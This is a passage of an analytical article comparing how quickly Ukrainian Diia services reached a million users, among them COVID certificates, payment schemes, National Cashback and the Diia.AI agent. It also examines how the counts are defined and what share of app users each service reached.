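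Far fewer people could use the certificates. Fewer than 3.5 million people in Ukraine were fully vaccinated in late August, Kyiv Post reported, and they also needed an ID card or biometric passport and an electronic signature. In one week, 500,000 people signed in to the app to get a certificate, but Fedorov counted only about 300,000 certificates at the end of that week. Some of the others were probably not yet eligible or lacked the right document.

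National Cashback refunds 10% of the price of Ukrainian-made goods, up to 3,000 hryvnias a month. Its public beta test began on 2 September 2024, according to UNN's *More than UAH 73 million of National Cashback has already been accrued*. Its measured uptake depends on what counts as joining, because shoppers had to open a special card at a bank and then select it in Diia, and many stopped after the first step.

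| Date | Opened a card or joined | Selected the card in Diia |
|---|---|---|
| After one week | over 880,000 | over 400,000 |
| 16 September 2024 | 1.2 million | over 638,000 |
| 23 September 2024 | almost 1.5 million | 812,000 |
| After four weeks | over 1.6 million | 926,000 |

The first row comes from UNN's *More than 400 thousand Ukrainians joined the beta test of National Cashback* (2024), the second from Interfax-Ukraine's *Almost UAH 3 mln in national cashback credited to 177,000 Ukrainians* (2024), and the third from Babel. The last comes from *"National cashback": 884 thousand Ukrainians already see accrued cashback in Diia*, published by AUB, a Ukrainian banking association.

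The programme had a million participants within two weeks, but after four weeks fewer than a million had finished the step in Diia. Both counts are accurate, and an official who wanted to announce a million quickly would naturally choose the first. Diia.AI has the same problem, since it has many more users than people who had a real exchange with the agent.

The table below compares the launches, followed by three services that are harder to compare. A blank cell means no published figure is available.

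| Service | Launch date | Diia app users at launch | What was counted | Time to a million | What people gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diia app | 6 February 2020 | 0 | Users | 3 days | Digital driving licence and vehicle certificate |
| COVID certificates | August 2021 | over 6 million | People with an international certificate | At least 4 weeks | Easier travel and entry to venues in the EU |
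| eSupport | 19 December 2021 | about 12 million | Applicants | Under 9 days, probably 1 or 2 | 1,000 hryvnias |
| National Cashback | 2 September 2024 | 20 to 21 million | Participants | 1 to 2 weeks | 10% back on Ukrainian goods |
| National Cashback, step in Diia | 2 September 2024 | 20 to 21 million | People who selected a card | Over 4 weeks | The same |
| Winter eSupport | 1 December 2024 | about 21 million | Applications | Under a day | 1,000 hryvnias per person |
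| Winter Support | 15 November 2025 | about 23 million | Applications | Under a day | 1,000 hryvnias per person |
| Diia.AI in the app | 14 May 2026 | about 24 million | Users | About 8 days | Advice, residence extracts, fine payments |
| eMaliatko | | | Families, over 600,000 so far | Not reached | Birth registration and related services |
| Vehicle re-registration | | | Transactions, over 76,000 in 2026 | | A legal change of owner |
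| Mriia | | | Active users | | Online grades, timetables and homework |

Some of the user totals are approximate. The 12 million for eSupport is an end-of-year figure from Ukrinform's *Number of Diia app users has grown almost five-fold over year* (2021), so it probably includes people who installed the app to claim the money. In the same report, Fedorov gives 2.5 million users for the end of 2020, far below the six million in other reports. Ukrinform's *Number of active users of Diia app exceeds 6M* describes the six million for August 2021 as active users, so the total then may have been larger.

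Diia.AI may hold a narrower record, as the fastest service inside the existing app to reach a million without offering people money. But the evidence is thin, because the table has a dated count for only one other such service, the COVID certificate.

Diia.Card, an account for receiving state payments, also passed one million holders. UNN's *More than a million Ukrainians already use Diia.Card for state payments* gives 13 August as the card's launch date but not how long it took to reach one million holders.

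### Births, car sales and weddings

Some of Diia's most useful services will never reach a million users in a week. Razomua.media reported that more than 600,000 families have used eMaliatko, which lets the parents of a newborn apply for up to nine services at once, including birth registration and benefits. Families can only use it when they have a baby, so publicity can do little to speed up its uptake.

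The total here also depends on whether the ministry counts families or services. If all 600,000 families had received the maximum of nine services, it could report 5.4 million services. The real number must be lower, but it could still be well over a million.

Vehicle re-registration has a smaller count, which includes only completed sales. People completed more than 76,000 sales through the app in 2026, according to the same article, which appeared after Diia.AI had passed a million users in May. If the count runs to late May, that is a little over 500 sales a day. Both the seller and the buyer must confirm each sale, so the service involved about 150,000 people. Re-registration also changes who legally owns the car and therefore who receives any fines.

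The portal version of Diia.AI issued roughly 30 income certificates a day between the end of September and March. The car service completed about 17 times as many transactions a day, even though ordering an income certificate is much easier than selling a car and people can need a certificate several times in their lives.

Diia's marriage service shows how many more people can take an easy step than a hard one. When the app had 21 million users, UNN reported Fedorov as saying that more than 1.3 million people had proposed through Diia, about 6,700 couples had applied to marry, and just over 600 had married. There was roughly one application for every 190 proposals. Proposing in the app takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, and many proposals were presumably jokes or sent by people who were already married. Describing all 1.3 million people as users of the marriage service would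 be correct in a sense, but very misleading.

The number of online marriages later grew. At the end of 2025, Fedorov put it at 270 a day, dev.ua reported. So a low completion rate soon after launch doesn't prove that a service has failed, including Diia.AI.

A user can open a Diia.AI chat alone in a second, with no documents and no consequences. In that respect, it is closer to sending a marriage proposal on Diia than to getting married on it. A million Diia.AI users and 76,000 car sales therefore can't be ranked on one scale, even though both appear in lists of Diia's achievements.

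Applications for payments fall somewhere in between, because applicants want the money but have only requested it. By the time of the 2021 briefing, the government had paid 2.3 million of the 4.5 million people who had applied for eSupport. Most applications for the first winter payment seem to have succeeded eventually. UNN's *Record number of Ukrainians applied for "winter support"* reports 14.4 million applications that year, and Zelenskyy said that over 14 million people had benefited.

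### Mriia's million active users

In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine reported a million active users for Mriia, a school platform it runs with the education ministry. Mriia has users in 4,700 schools, an average of just over 200 per school. Pupils can see their timetable and grades, parents can follow attendance, and teachers can plan lessons and set homework.

The announcement doesn't define "active", which could mean using the platform once a week or once a term. But teachers have entered more than 250 million grades, 28 million homework tasks and 41.3 million lesson topics, which suggests regular use.

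However, Mriia's users had less choice about using it than Diia.AI's did. Once a school keeps its grades on the platform, its teachers have to use it and parents have a strong reason to. The one-million figure is therefore good evidence that schools have adopted Mriia, but weaker evidence that families like it.

The closest figure for Diia.AI is the number of people who had an active dialogue with it, just over a million in the first two months. That running total includes people who used the agent only once, while Mriia's million excludes such users if "active" has its usual meaning.

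### The million as a share of app users

Diia had slightly more users when Diia.AI launched than when the recent winter payments did, and many more than when the services of 2020 and 2021 did. One million users is about 4% of the app's 24 million, and the 3 million that EconoTimes reported for the first month is 12.5%. As a share of Diia's users, the agent's uptake looks slower against some earlier services than the raw numbers suggest.

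| Service | Count | Period | Share of app users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSupport, 2021 | 5.5 million applicants | 9 days | about 46% |
| Winter Support, 2025 | 5 million applications | 2 days | about 22% |
| COVID certificates, 2021 | almost 1 million people | about 5 weeks | about 16% |
| Winter eSupport, 2024 | 2.5 million applications | 1 day | about 12% |
| Diia.AI in the app | 1 million users | about 8 days | about 4% |
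| Diia.AI in the app | 3 million users | 1 month | 12.5% |
| Diia.AI in the app | 5.5 million users | 2 months | about 23% |
| National Cashback, step in Diia | 926,000 people | 4 weeks | about 4% |

Diia.AI took a month to reach the share of users that the 2024 winter payment reached in a day. The winter payment percentages are somewhat too high because they include applications for children. Excluding them lowers the 2024 figure to about 9%, which the agent would have reached in two or three weeks.

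Measuring uptake as a share of app users changes the comparison with COVID certificates the most. In absolute numbers, Diia.AI reached a million users about four times as fast as the certificate. As a share of app users, the two grew at nearly the same pace, although the certificate was open only to vaccinated people and Diia.AI to everyone. If the figure of six million app users in 2021 counted only active users, the certificate's share would be lower, and Diia.AI would have grown faster by this measure too.

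National Cashback was still slower than the agent by either measure. The agent reached 4% of app users in about eight days, while the cashback programme took four weeks, even though it paid people. The extra step at the bank is the most likely reason.

By mid-July the agent had reached 23% of app users, close to the 25% Ovcharenko had used the previous autumn to illustrate an enormous load. The load was probably much lighter than he feared, because most of those users never had a conversation with it.

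### Why the agent grew faster in the app than on the portal

On the portal, the agent gained 350,000 users in about 256 days, or roughly 1,370 a day. In its first eight days in the app, it gained about 125,000 a day, 91 times as many.

The app's larger user base explains only a small part of the agent's faster uptake there. The app has four times as many users as the portal, which has 6 million according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's summary of an interview with Ovcharenko. If the agent had attracted the same share of users per day in the app as on the portal, it would have gained about 5,500 a day, or 44,000 in eight days, instead of a million.

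Daily traffic is a better guide to how many people see a new button on a given day than the number who have ever used the app or portal. A ministry official counted more than 37 million uses of the portal in 2024, or about 100,000 a day. Fedorov put the number of daily users of digital government services at 1.2 million, most of them presumably in the app. On these numbers, the app is about 12 times as busy as the portal. The ratio is rough because one figure counts uses and the other counts people, and they come from different years.

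| Period | Portal | App | App ÷ portal | After allowing for total users (4 times) | After allowing for daily traffic (12 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 4,364 | 100,000 | 23 | about 6 | about 2 |
| First two weeks | 20,000 | almost 2 million | almost 100 | about 25 | about 8 |
| Average a day, over 256 days on the portal and 8 in the app | 1,370 | 125,000 | 91 | about 23 | about 8 |

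Traffic accounts for most of the difference on the first day, but over two weeks an eightfold gap remains. (That row relies on Koval's figure of almost 2 million, which may cover up to three weeks. If so, the gap is smaller.)

Part of the remaining gap may come from how the ministry counts users. People on the portal sent several messages each on average, while only about 18% of the app's users by July had an active dialogue. If the same share applied to the first million, the app gained about 22,500 users a day who were comparable to the portal's, or 16 times the portal's rate. The app's heavier traffic would explain nearly all of that difference. This comparison holds only if the portal's count excludes people who opened the chat and wrote nothing, which the ministry has never confirmed.

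Novelty explains less of the agent's uptake in the app than one might expect. The agent was newer when it opened on the portal, where it drew 4,364 people on the first day and then an average of about 1,200 a day for the rest of the first fortnight. In the app, the daily number rose from 100,000 on launch day to an average of about 129,000 over the following week. Curiosity alone would normally produce a peak and then a fall, as it did on the portal.

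The icon's position in the app's bottom menu fits this pattern better, because people see it whenever they open Diia to show a passport or pay a tax. Delays in updating the app would also help explain why the first day was not the busiest.

Publicity, including the summit announcement and the Ministry of Digital Transformation's invitation to test the agent, must have added some users. Between late May and mid-July, after most of the launch publicity had passed, the agent gained about 78,000 to 87,000 new users a day. At that pace it would have gained 620,000 to 700,000 in its first eight days, so as a rough estimate, publicity and novelty together brought in the other 300,000 to 380,000 of the million.

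That is probably an overestimate. The people who open Diia most often would have noticed the icon first, so the number of new users would have fallen over time even without any publicity. The launch therefore brought in perhaps at most a third of the first million, and the rest came from the app's ordinary traffic.

The 350,000 people who tried the agent on the portal were nearly 6% of the portal's 6 million users, a higher share than the first million users represented in the app. The app version passed that share at about 1.4 million users, within two or three weeks of its release, while the portal version took more than eight months to reach it.
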